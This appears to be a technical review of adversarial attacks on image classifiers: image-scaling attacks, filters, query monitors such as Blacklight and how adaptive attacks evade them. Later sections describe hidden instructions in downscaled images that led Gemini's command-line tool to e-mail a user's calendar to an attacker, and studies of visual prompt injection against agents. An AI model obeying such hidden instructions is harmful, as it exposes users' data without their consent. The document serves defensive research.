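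A defender can also mitigate an attack without detecting it when the model comes from an untrusted supplier. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025) remove the effect of backdoors without finding them, for tasks in which the true answers follow a linear or other simple polynomial rule. For example, if the rule L is linear, then L(x) = L(x + r) − L(r) for any r. The defender can therefore compute the answer for a suspicious input x from the model's answers on two random-looking inputs, x + r and r, which are unlikely to activate the backdoor.

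### Guarantees for classifiers that may abstain

Defenders also have a positive result. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a learning algorithm whose guarantees hold for arbitrary test inputs, even from a white-box attacker with unlimited computing power. The classifier may abstain, and the algorithm sees all the test inputs, without labels, before it answers.

*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that when inputs can be arbitrary, a learner needs both the option to abstain and access to the test inputs. Suppose the right rule labels every number in some interval "yes", and all the training examples lie between 0 and 10 and have that label. The interval might end at 10 or continue past 50, so the examples don't determine the label of 50, and a careful learner abstains. If the learner can see the test inputs, it can look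 for rules that fit the training data equally well but disagree about some of those inputs, and abstain where they disagree.

The guarantee depends on the VC dimension, d, a measure of how flexible a class of rules is. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For intervals it is 2, because no interval can include two outer points and leave out one between them. With n examples, according to *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), the share of test inputs that the classifier labels wrongly is at most about

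√(d/n)

ignoring constants and logarithms, while it rejects only a small share of future ordinary inputs. If d is 10 and n is 100,000, the error is about 1%.

The guarantee allows the classifier to reject everything the attacker sends, as a detector should. But it only limits the share of errors across a whole set of inputs. An error rate of 1% on 10,000 inputs still means 100 errors, and an attacker may need only one. A deployed system would also have to wait for a batch of images before answering. And the VC dimension of a modern image classifier is typically so large compared with its training set that the bound on the error rate exceeds 1, which any classifier would satisfy.

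More generally, Gluch et al. prove in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that tasks with simple classes of rules, meaning those with bounded VC dimension, allow defenses against all attackers. They also use cryptography to construct a task where an efficient attacker can produce inputs that look just like ordinary data and fool every efficient defender.

### Agreement with the experiments

The closest match between theory and measurement comes from certified defenses, which prove for each image that no change within a bound can succeed. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered reached 39% accuracy at 4/255. By the converse theorem, this implies a slow detector with 39% at 8/255, and an efficient certified detector, developed separately, reached 37% at that size. At twice these sizes, the implied detector had 33% and the efficient one 32%. Tramèr cautions that slow certified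 classifiers are easy to build in principle, by checking every image within the bound, so a mismatch would have meant little. The match still fits his view that a reject option roughly doubles the size of change a defense can handle.

For detectors without certificates, the theorem and the adaptive tests mostly cast doubt on the same detectors. Kernel density is one of those whose reported figures are implausible under the theorem, and Carlini and Wagner had already evaded it in 2017. But most practical detectors have done worse than the theorem allows. In principle, a detector should be able to handle changes twice as large as a robust classifier can, with the same accuracy. Even the class-specific detectors of Yin and colleagues did worse than an ordinary adversarially trained classifier against changes of the same size.

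## Tests of repaired scaling and of query monitoring

Tramèr's theorem makes it unlikely that a detector examining one image at a time can reliably judge every slightly altered image. A defender can instead repair the scaling step, so that attackers cannot use it to hide a picture or mount a joint attack. A defender can also monitor the sequence of images a system receives, because a black-box attacker usually has to send thousands of similar ones.

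### Scaling that uses every pixel

Image-scaling attacks work because a few pixels determine most of the output. Quiring, Klein and colleagues derive two requirements for a robust scaling algorithm. Its kernel must be at least as wide as the scaling ratio, so that it reads every pixel, and it must weight them all equally. Area scaling meets both by averaging each block of pixels.

Suppose the scaling ratio is 3 and an attacker wants to darken a block of nine gray pixels from 128 to an average of 48. They can lower all nine pixels by 80 levels, or set five to black and lower a sixth by 80. A person would see either change if the attacker made it across a whole picture.

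The 2020 tests used both strategies because the standard attack treats rows and columns separately and does not apply to area scaling. Both attacks always produced the label the attacker wanted, but they overwrote so much of the source image that the target was visible every time. The peak signal-to-noise ratio averaged 8.6 decibels for the first strategy and 6.7 for the second, which correspond to typical differences of about 95 and 118 brightness levels per pixel.

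The attacks improved, to averages of 16 and 12 decibels, when the attacker picked the source image that most resembled the target after scaling. The first average is slightly above the 15 decibels that Quiring, Klein and colleagues had set as the minimum for a successful attack, so their conclusion that area scaling withstood the attacks depends on inspecting the images, in which the target was still visible.

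Pillow's bilinear and bicubic algorithms also read every pixel, although they give more weight to the middle of each kernel. Standard attacks on the bilinear version produced the intended label 87% of the time, but study participants always noticed the hidden picture. An adaptive attack concentrated the change on two pixels and changed the others by at most 10 levels. Out of 120 image pairs for each algorithm, it succeeded on none with bilinear scaling and one with bicubic, and that image had obvious traces of the target.

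### Which algorithm a developer gets by default

Many developers never choose a scaling algorithm and so use their library's default. The table gives the defaults that Quiring, Klein and colleagues found in library versions from 2019. Later releases may differ, so a developer should check the installed version.

| Library | Default algorithm | Reads every pixel at large ratios |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV 4.1, used by Caffe | Bilinear, fixed width | No |
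| TensorFlow 1.14 | Bilinear, fixed width | No |
| Pillow 6.0, used through PyTorch | Bilinear, width grows with the ratio | Yes |
| Pillow 6.0, used directly | Nearest-neighbor | No |

The same library could therefore be safe or vulnerable depending on how a program called it. Knowing that a program uses bilinear scaling is also not enough to tell whether it is safe. Bilinear scaling can be equivalent to nearest-neighbor scaling at odd whole-number ratios, and in this version of TensorFlow it is equivalent at every whole-number ratio.

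### Filters that rebuild the vulnerable pixels

If a developer cannot replace the scaling algorithm, a filter can clean the image before scaling. Quiring, Klein and colleagues proposed a median filter and a random filter, which the clean-filter detector later reused. Both rebuild each pixel that the scaling algorithm reads, using a window of pixels twice as wide and twice as high as the scaling ratio. At a ratio of 3, with nearest-neighbor scaling, the window has 36 pixels. The filters leave out the four that the algorithm reads, because an attacker may have altered them, and use either the median of the other 32 or one of them chosen at random.

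Both filters stopped every fixed image-scaling attack in the tests. To check that the filtered images were still usable, the researchers compared the classifier's label for each one with its label for the unattacked, unfiltered source. The labels matched for at least 99.6% of attack images with the median filter and for between 88% and 98% with the random filter, depending on the scaling algorithm. Results on harmless photographs were similar, so the random filter changes some labels even when there is no attack.

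An adaptive attacker can also change the neighboring pixels so that the filter puts the planted value back. Against the median filter, this attack began to work only when the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each window. Changing 20% already left clear traces, and most people in a second user study noticed the hidden picture. The random filter required even more changes, because the attacker has to make the planted value common enough that a random choice is likely to pick it.

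### The filters against the joint attack

The median filter's strength depends on how far the attacker needs to move the median. Suppose nine neighboring pixels have the values 96 through 104, with a median of 100. To raise the median to 200, the attacker must change five pixels by almost 100 levels each. To raise it to 102, they need only change the 100 and the 101 to 102. An image-scaling attack usually needs a large change like the first, while a joint attack can use a small one like the second.

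Gao and colleagues found that an unmodified search did badly against this median filter. Raising a single pixel moves the median only until the pixel passes its neighbors, and raising it further makes the change larger without affecting the output. They therefore calculated the search direction as if the filter took a weighted average of the middle 60% of the values, which spreads the change over several pixels with values near the median. The pipeline under attack still used the real median.

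The table gives the results for ImageNet with HopSkipJump and 20,000 queries per image. Success means fooling the classifier with a scaled L2 size of at most 1.0.

| Attack | Success rate | Median scaled L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 53% | 0.94 |
| Joint attack, no filter | 90% | 0.28 |
| Joint attack, median filter, unmodified search | 34% | 2.31 |
| Joint attack, median filter, adapted search | 67% | 0.68 |

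The median filter thus left a weakness that attackers could exploit. With 15,000 queries, the adapted attack succeeded 58% of the time, more often than the attack on the classifier alone did with 20,000. The difference was smaller with Sign-OPT, the other search method (59% compared with 52%).

Gao and colleagues count the median filter among the defenses that fail, but it removed most of what the attacker had gained from scaling. The joint attack's advantage over the attack on the classifier alone shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4, and in the white-box example from 3.0 to 1.2. A defender with no other option is therefore better off using the median filter.

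In experiments with the random filter, attacking the whole pipeline gave no advantage over attacking the classifier alone, even with white-box access. An attacker cannot predict which neighboring pixel the filter will pick, but can calculate the average result over all its choices without querying the system. Gao and colleagues showed that this average is the same as the output of a scaling algorithm that weights all pixels equally, so no pixels are better than others for hiding a disturbance. Their proof uses a simplified filter that may pick any pixel in a window, whereas the original leaves out the pixels that the scaling algorithm reads.

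### A criterion for a sound repair

Based on these results, Gao and colleagues treat a filter and a scaling algorithm together as a new scaling algorithm, and consider the repair sound if this combination weights all pixels equally. This is a more demanding test than blocking known image-scaling attacks, which the median filter did.

In white-box tests, a joint attack gained nothing from Pillow's bilinear scaling or OpenCV's area scaling. Pillow's bilinear scaling seems to fail the criterion, since each of its kernels gives more weight to the pixels in the middle, but the attack probably gained nothing from it because the kernels overlap. A pixel at the edge of one kernel is near the middle of the next, and when the scaling ratio is a whole number, all pixels have the same total weight, except near the border of the image.

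The overlap also makes some attacks harder. At a ratio of 3, the weights along a row are 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9, and each kernel shares two pixels with the next. By a calculation that extends the one in the paper, a smooth disturbance needs a change of the same scaled L2 size as an attack on the classifier alone. A fine checkerboard needs one about 2.5 times as large, because neighboring outputs require opposite changes to the pixels they share. The criterion should therefore apply to a pixel's total influence on the small image rather than to each kernel separately.

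Repairing the scaling has several drawbacks. Area scaling and both filters were much slower than nearest-neighbor scaling in the 2020 tests, although the filters took only about a tenth as long as the VGG19 classifier that followed them. The running time of the median filter, but not the random filter, also grows with the square of the scaling ratio. Equal weighting can blur details that the classifier needs. A classifier trained on images from one scaling algorithm may also do worse on images from another, so the operator may have to retrain it or replace a library that other software depends on.

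Area scaling has another drawback when an image has been attacked, because it dilutes the altered pixels without removing them. Quiring, Klein and colleagues found that what remained no longer produced the attacker's label but sometimes led the classifier to a different wrong label.

Repairing the scaling step does not make the classifier harder to fool. An ordinary adversarial example works as well with perfect scaling as it would with no scaling step. The attack on the classifier alone succeeded 53% of the time, so a black-box attacker can still achieve roughly that rate after the repair. An attacker with white-box access can do better.

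### Fingerprints of past queries

The attacker sent 20,000 images to reach that 53%, and most of them were nearly identical to others in the series. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) presents a monitor that checks for this repetition. On ImageNet, consecutive queries in an attack were 20 to 380 times closer to each other than two random photographs were.

Comparing each new image with a million stored ones took 23 minutes, so the monitor compares short fingerprints instead. It makes them in four steps:

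1. It adds a secret random offset to every color value and rounds the result to steps of 50 levels, so that most small changes disappear.
2. It arranges the values in a single row and computes a hash of every run of 20 neighboring values. A hash is a short code from which nobody can practically recover the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values and therefore 3,053 runs.
3. It sorts the hashes by number and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.
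4. It flags the image if more than 25 of these hashes match those of any one earlier image.

Moving a single value to a different step changes at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes, so two nearly identical images have almost identical fingerprints. Because the system refuses to answer flagged queries, the attacker does not get the labels that guide the search.

Earlier monitors kept a separate record for each user and banned suspicious accounts. In one example from Li and colleagues, an attacker who opened a new account after every ban got answers to 322 of 328 queries. Blacklight keeps one record for all users, so changing accounts does not help the attacker.

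Li and colleagues tested the query monitor against eight black-box attacks on four image collections. It detected every attack before the attack finished, usually within the first 2 to 8 queries, and refusing the flagged queries cut the success rate to zero. On ImageNet, it flagged 98.7% of the queries in a HopSkipJump attack that would otherwise have succeeded 99% of the time. The Boundary attack, which starts from a picture of another class, took the longest to detect, at an average of up to 42 queries.

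The false positive rate was below 0.1% on the four collections. On photographs from Flickr, where pictures with the same label can be very alike, it ranged from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". Li and colleagues cite 300 million images a day for Facebook's moderation systems, so even a rate of 0.1% would mean 300,000 wrongly refused images a day. However, refusing an image burdens an honest user less than banning their account.

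### What the fingerprint analysis assumes

An earlier version of the paper, *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020), gives an upper bound on the probability that the monitor flags a pair of images. If D of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,053 hashes differ from those of another image, the bound is

Σ C(3053 − D, k) · C(D, 50 − k) / C(3053, 50), for k from 26 to 50

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance of drawing more than 25 shared hashes in a random sample of 50. It is about 99% when 1,000 hashes differ and about 1% when 2,000 do, so the monitor separates similar from dissimilar images sharply.

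The conclusion that the query monitor catches attacks depends on attack queries differing in far fewer hashes than harmless images do. That was true of the published attacks, whose inventors had no reason to spread their queries out. But the bound does not limit how far apart an attacker can place queries.

A calculation not in the paper suggests that they need not be very far apart. With steps of 50 levels, changing a color value by c levels moves it to a different step with a probability of roughly c/50. A run of 20 values keeps its hash only if none of them moves to a different step. If each moves with a probability of 3.4%, about half the runs change, since 0.966²⁰ is about 0.5. That takes an average change of less than two levels per value, which a person would hardly notice.

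The 2020 version also simulated attackers who learn the exact gradient from every query and so need far fewer queries. The monitor detected all such attacks modeled on Carlini-Wagner, but only 81% of those modeled on projected gradient descent, which takes larger steps.

### An attack that learns from refusals

An attacker learns from every refusal that a query was too similar to an earlier one. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) used this to build an adaptive attack in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*. The attacker first tries random changes of different sizes to find the smallest size that the system seldom refuses. The attacker then uses changes of that size in the main attack and replaces any query that the system still refuses. The attacker also adjusts the step length and the search for the class boundary in the same way.

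The attacker doesn't need to know which monitor is running, or whether there is one. The monitor stayed active throughout the tests. The table gives the results against Blacklight on ImageNet, with 100 images per attack and at most 100,000 queries per image. The averages cover successful attempts only.

| Attack | Model returns | Success, ordinary version | Success, adaptive version | Average queries |
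|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square | Scores | 0% | 84% | 173 |
| SurFree | Label only | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
| HopSkipJump | Label only | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| QEBA | Label only | 0% | 50% | 37,924 |
| Boundary | Label only | 0% | 38% | 4,262 |

Blacklight still gave some protection against HopSkipJump and QEBA, which had to produce a chosen wrong label without seeing any scores. But attackers can choose their method, and SurFree succeeded 93% of the time when any wrong label counted as success. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive HopSkipJump attack succeeded 82% of the time.

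Li and colleagues had reason to expect their monitor to hold, because it had resisted an older evasion method that randomly rotates, shifts or zooms each query. Feng and colleagues confirmed that this method mostly fails. A large random transformation hides the similarity between queries but also spoils the information the attacker wants from the answer. Feng and colleagues' attack does better because it uses the refusals to find a change just large enough to hide the similarity.

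Strengthening the monitor did little to stop the attacks. When Feng and colleagues loosened Blacklight's matching rule so that it flagged less similar pairs, the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million images, and every attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The NES attack succeeded at least 96% of the time against two other kinds of fingerprint, both designed to recognize edited copies of a picture. When Blacklight was combined with a second monitor, the Square attack still succeeded 95% of the time, because the attacker can treat the two monitors as one.

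The system could hide its refusals by returning random labels, but Feng and colleagues expect an attacker to recognize such answers from their statistics. With random labels, an honest user who sends the same unaltered photograph twice could also get a wrong label.

Monitoring made attacks require more queries. At typical rates of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, the extra queries cost from less than $1 to about $18 per image. That could discourage someone who wants to alter thousands of images, but it would do little to discourage someone who needs only one.

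The two-stage monitor in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) addresses the false positives that come with a low threshold. But if the system still refuses the queries that both stages flag, the refusals give an attacker the same kind of information as before.

### Where to place the monitor, and attacks it never sees

Li et al. and Feng et al. used images that were already the classifier's input size, so neither study covers a joint attack. When images are scaled, an attacker could easily disguise each query by randomly changing the pixels that the scaling algorithm ignores. This would alter the fingerprint of the full-size file without affecting the search. A monitor should therefore fingerprint the scaled image that the classifier receives. Area scaling would also remove this option, because every pixel would affect the scaled image.

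Some attacks give a query monitor almost no related images to compare. An attacker who has identified the scaling step can hide a picture in a single image. An attacker can also prepare an adversarial example on a substitute model, which is their own model that resembles the target, and submit only the finished image. Training the substitute may require some queries to the target, but these can be ordinary, unrelated photographs, and an attacker who already has a similar public model may need none.

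Li and colleagues do not test substitute-model attacks. They note that these attacks work less well against large models or when the attacker wants a particular wrong label, and they suggest combining the monitor with adversarial training on examples from several models. That combination would again depend on making the classifier harder to fool.

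## Observations of deployed systems

In a laboratory, researchers assemble the pipeline themselves, so they know its scaling algorithm, filter and classifier. The operator of a commercial service usually keeps these details private and can change them at any time. Researchers published tests on commercial image classifiers in 2019 and 2022, and on vision-language models from 2025.

### Four commercial classifiers in 2019

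Xiao and colleagues attacked the image-recognition services of Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. They used probe images to infer each service's scaling step, which took a few minutes at most. They collected 935 photographs in 17 categories and hid the same picture of a sheep in every one. None of the original photographs showed sheep or similar animals.

Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent ranked "sheep" or "goat" first for all 935 images. Azure's answers were harder to score because they included a description as well as tags, but Azure tagged more than 60% of the images "sheep" with confidence above 0.9.

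The perfect score on three services is less informative than the sample size suggests. Once the researchers had the right scaling step, each service was in effect tested on almost the same small image 935 times, because the attack keeps the scaled image very close to its target. The result shows that the researchers had inferred the scaling correctly and could hide this sheep in many different photographs. It provides little evidence about other hidden pictures, and the researchers did not test whether people noticed anything odd.

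The researchers reported the problem to all four companies. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and were working on a fix, while Microsoft acknowledged it and was discussing possible solutions.

### The joint attack on Tencent's service

In 2022, Gao and colleagues reported testing their joint attack on Tencent's image-analysis service. They used 100 ImageNet photographs and made 3,000 queries for each, at a cost of $1.18 per image. They counted an attack as successful if it lowered the original label's score from above 50% to below 10%, with a scaled L2 size of at most 2.0. The search did not use the scores.

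| Queries per image | Success without exploiting scaling | Success of joint attack | Median size without exploiting scaling | Median size of joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.9% | 25.9% | 10.57 | 4.24 |
| 2,000 | 18.2% | 43.1% | 6.64 | 2.93 |
| 3,000 | 21.8% | 51.7% | 7.42 | 1.92 |

These percentages can't come from exactly 100 images. They fit 58 images for the joint attack and 55 for the ordinary one, which would make the final results 30 successes out of 58 and 12 out of 55. A likely reason is that Gao and colleagues counted only photographs for which the service was more than 50% confident in its first label.

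If the two samples are independent, the gap of 30 percentage points has a margin of error of about ±17 points, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The ordinary attack's median change grew between 2,000 and 3,000 queries, which also suggests noise. At the three query limits, the joint attack's median change was smaller by a factor of 2.3 to 3.9, roughly in line with the laboratory results.

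Gao and colleagues relied on Xiao and colleagues' 2019 inference about which scaling algorithm Tencent used. If both teams tested the same service, either Tencent had not yet deployed its fix or the fix had not removed the attacker's advantage.

The researchers also prepared adversarial examples on a substitute model and submitted them to Tencent's service. The success rate was again considerably higher when the attack exploited the scaling step. The substitute had to be adversarially trained, because examples made on an ordinary model did not fool the service.

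### Instructions that appear after scaling

Many vision-language models can read text in an image, and some can also use other software on a person's behalf, so a hidden instruction can do more than cause a wrong label. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes images containing instructions that became readable only after a system had shrunk the images. The attack worked on Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Gemini's command-line tool, web interface and programming interface. It also worked on Genspark, another company's AI product.

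In the most serious demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool a harmless-looking image, and the tool sent the user's calendar data to the attacker's e-mail address through Zapier, a service that connects AI programs to other applications. The setup allowed every such action without the user's confirmation.

According to AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a second-hand summary for investors, Google did not consider the attack a security vulnerability in its default configuration, because users had to override safety settings first. Trail of Bits says it used the default configuration for Zapier's connection. Both statements can be true, since adding that connection changed how the Google tool handled approvals. In its reply, Google addressed only what the model could do after reading the instruction, and did not dispute that the model received a different image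 from the one the user saw. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* covered the findings without a statement from any vendor.

Trail of Bits does not report the number of attempts or the success rate. Its demonstrations show that the attack was possible on these products in 2025, but not how often it would work or whether it still does.

The company recommends that developers limit the size of uploads rather than shrink images. If a system does transform an image, it should show users a preview of exactly what the model receives. Vertex AI Studio instead displayed the large image while the model received the small one. Developers also have to make sure that the preview isn't scaled again for display, since Xiao and colleagues found that web browsers can produce the same deceptive effect. A preview offers no protection when an AI agent collects images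 unsupervised.

Trail of Bits considers it more important to limit what an instruction in an image can trigger, in particular by requiring the user's explicit confirmation before any sensitive action. This would also help against instructions that arrive in other ways. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the abstract of a Black Hat Europe talk on the same work, extends the concern to audio transformations and to dithering, which imitates colors with patterns of dots.

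### The 84.5% claim

*Chameleon* (December 2025) claims a success rate of 84.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1% for attacks that do not adapt to the model's answers. The method starts with random noise and changes it step by step according to those answers.

Neither figure appears in the paper's results, which list 87 successes in 100 trials for one search method and 91 in 100 for another. All the trials used a single model and a set of 20 images. Because the trials reused images, the sample is less varied than 100 different images would be.

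The paper also does not make clear what counted as a success. It separately reports how often the model gave an unintended classification or response, and the rates are the same 87% and 91%. Some successes may therefore be cases where the model changed its answer without following a hidden instruction. Noise alone can change an answer, and the paper has no comparison with random noise of the same strength.

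The changes made by the first search method could also show as grain in a smooth area such as sky, since their average distance corresponds to a typical change of about 22 brightness levels per color value. *Chameleon* calls the changes imperceptible but reports no test with people.

The efficiency figures also conflict. The first search method needed an average of 23.4 rounds, each of which should include a call to the model, but the paper reports only 12.5 calls per trial. At the stated 26 seconds per call, the average time of 127 seconds allows about five calls. The published procedure also shrinks the image before sending it, so a success may not depend on how Google's service scales images. The claimed success rate is therefore weak evidence about scaling attacks on the deployed product.

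### A controlled test of four models

In a more careful experiment, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined 30 hidden instructions with 10 kinds of scene and fixed the resulting 300 test images before sending any to the commercial models. Shrinking the images to 64 × 64 pixels made the instruction readable in 60.3% of cases for GPT-4o, 57.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 62.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus and 54.3% for Gemini 3 Flash.

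The researchers shrank the images themselves. They describe the smallest size as a stress test, not as the size these services use internally. At 336 × 336 pixels, the average success rate was only 5.6%. Their prompt also asked what text was visible, which would encourage a model to look for hidden words.

In a further test, AI agents used web pages that contained the images. Gemini 3 Flash noticed the instruction in 67.7% of cases but took a relevant harmful action in only 4.0%, compared with 2.3% for baseline images. GPT-4o took a harmful action in 3.7% of cases, compared with 1.7% for baseline images. If each rate covers all 300 cases, these increases amount to five and six cases, which could be due to chance.

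In a separate test on an open model, area scaling, which withstands ordinary image-scaling attacks, cut the success rate only from 68% to 67%. The ScaleGuard detector cut the number of successful attacks from 17 to 6 out of 40, even after the attackers had trained once on images that evaded it. However, it rejected only 27.5% of the attack images, down from 40% before this training, and one round of training is a limited test of an adaptive attacker.

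### Detectors and the images that fooled these systems

None of these studies ran a published scaling-artifact detector on the images that had fooled a deployed system. Xiao and colleagues tested their own detectors on the same 935 photographs, but with different pictures hidden in them. Gao and colleagues compared detector scores only for laboratory images. Kim and colleagues came closest in 2020, when they sent commercial services the few attack images that Decamouflage had missed.

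Hidden text should often be detectable, because it replaces content. In an example published by Trail of Bits, dark areas of a picture turned red after scaling, and black lettering stood out against them. Suppose the red covers a fifth of a 224 × 224 image and raises the red values there by 80 levels, which raises grayscale brightness by about 24. With nearest-neighbor scaling from 672 × 672 pixels, the calculation used for a hidden picture would give peaks in the frequency spectrum about 13 times the background of an ordinary photograph.

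A rescaling check might still miss the change, because it adds only about 100 to the mean squared difference in grayscale, less than half the standard deviation that Kim and colleagues measured among harmless photographs. A short instruction in one corner of the image would have a smaller effect on the results of both tests.

A defender can also scan the scaled image for text, since the instruction has to be legible to the model. However, *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that the security company DeepKeep found that text scanners missed distorted lettering that models could still read.

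A joint attack contains no text or second picture for a detector to find. At the limit that Gao and colleagues set for Tencent, an attack on the same 672-pixel image would change each color value the scaler reads by about 4 levels on average. On a flat image, this would add about 14 to the rescaling score. Good results on hidden instructions would therefore not show that a detector could have caught the attack on Tencent's service.

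### Evidence of malicious use

Researchers carried out all of these attacks as demonstrations. Xiao and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they had no evidence of anyone using scaling attacks to corrupt public training data. The later studies and the press coverage contain no confirmed cases of malicious use either. This is weak evidence that malicious use has never happened, because an operator who doesn't compare the large and small images may never notice an attack.

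People do hide instructions to AI models in practice. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* lists several cases from 2026. Microsoft found 31 companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, and a study of 196,682 resumes found hidden instructions in about 1%. In Connecticut, a man suing a surgery group used tiny white type to hide instructions to AI models in a court filing. None of these cases is reported to have involved image scaling. White text on a white page is much easier to produce than a scaling attack and requires no knowledge of the system's scaling step.

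Operators have published little that helps readers judge their defenses. Google describes several layers of protection against injected instructions in Gemini. These layers can block material, filter it or let it through for a second check. We found no detection rate or false positive rate for scaling attacks from any operator.

### False alarms among a million uploads

Without such figures, nobody outside these companies can say how many uploads are attacks. That number largely determines whether an alarm means anything. If a share π of uploads are attacks, and a detector has a detection rate d and a false positive rate f, then

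share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If one upload in 10,000 is an attack and the false positive rate is 1%, a detector that catches every attack raises 100 true alarms and 9,999 false ones per million uploads. Since it already catches every attack, only a lower false positive rate can improve the ratio of true to false alarms.

The table is still based on perfect detection and one attack per 10,000 images. Its last column shows how many harmless test images the detector would have to pass without a false alarm to support each false-alarm rate with 95% confidence.

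| False positive rate | False alarms per million uploads | Share of alarms that are real | Harmless test images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 50% | about 30,000 |

The published tests are too small to establish the lower false positive rates. ScaleGuard rejected none of 70 clean images in its main test, but a detector with a false positive rate of 4% could produce the same result. On a million similar images, that rate would mean about 40,000 false alarms. The clean images were also matched to the attack scenes, so the rate on ordinary uploads may be different.

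The same detector is far more useful where attacks are common. If 1% of uploads contained a hidden instruction, as in the resume study, a million uploads would produce 10,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones.

The amount of work alarms create also depends on the response to them. Checking the 10,099 alarms in the first example by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take about 84 hours. Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions takes much less time, and most false alarms would need no response if the harmless images never led to such an action.
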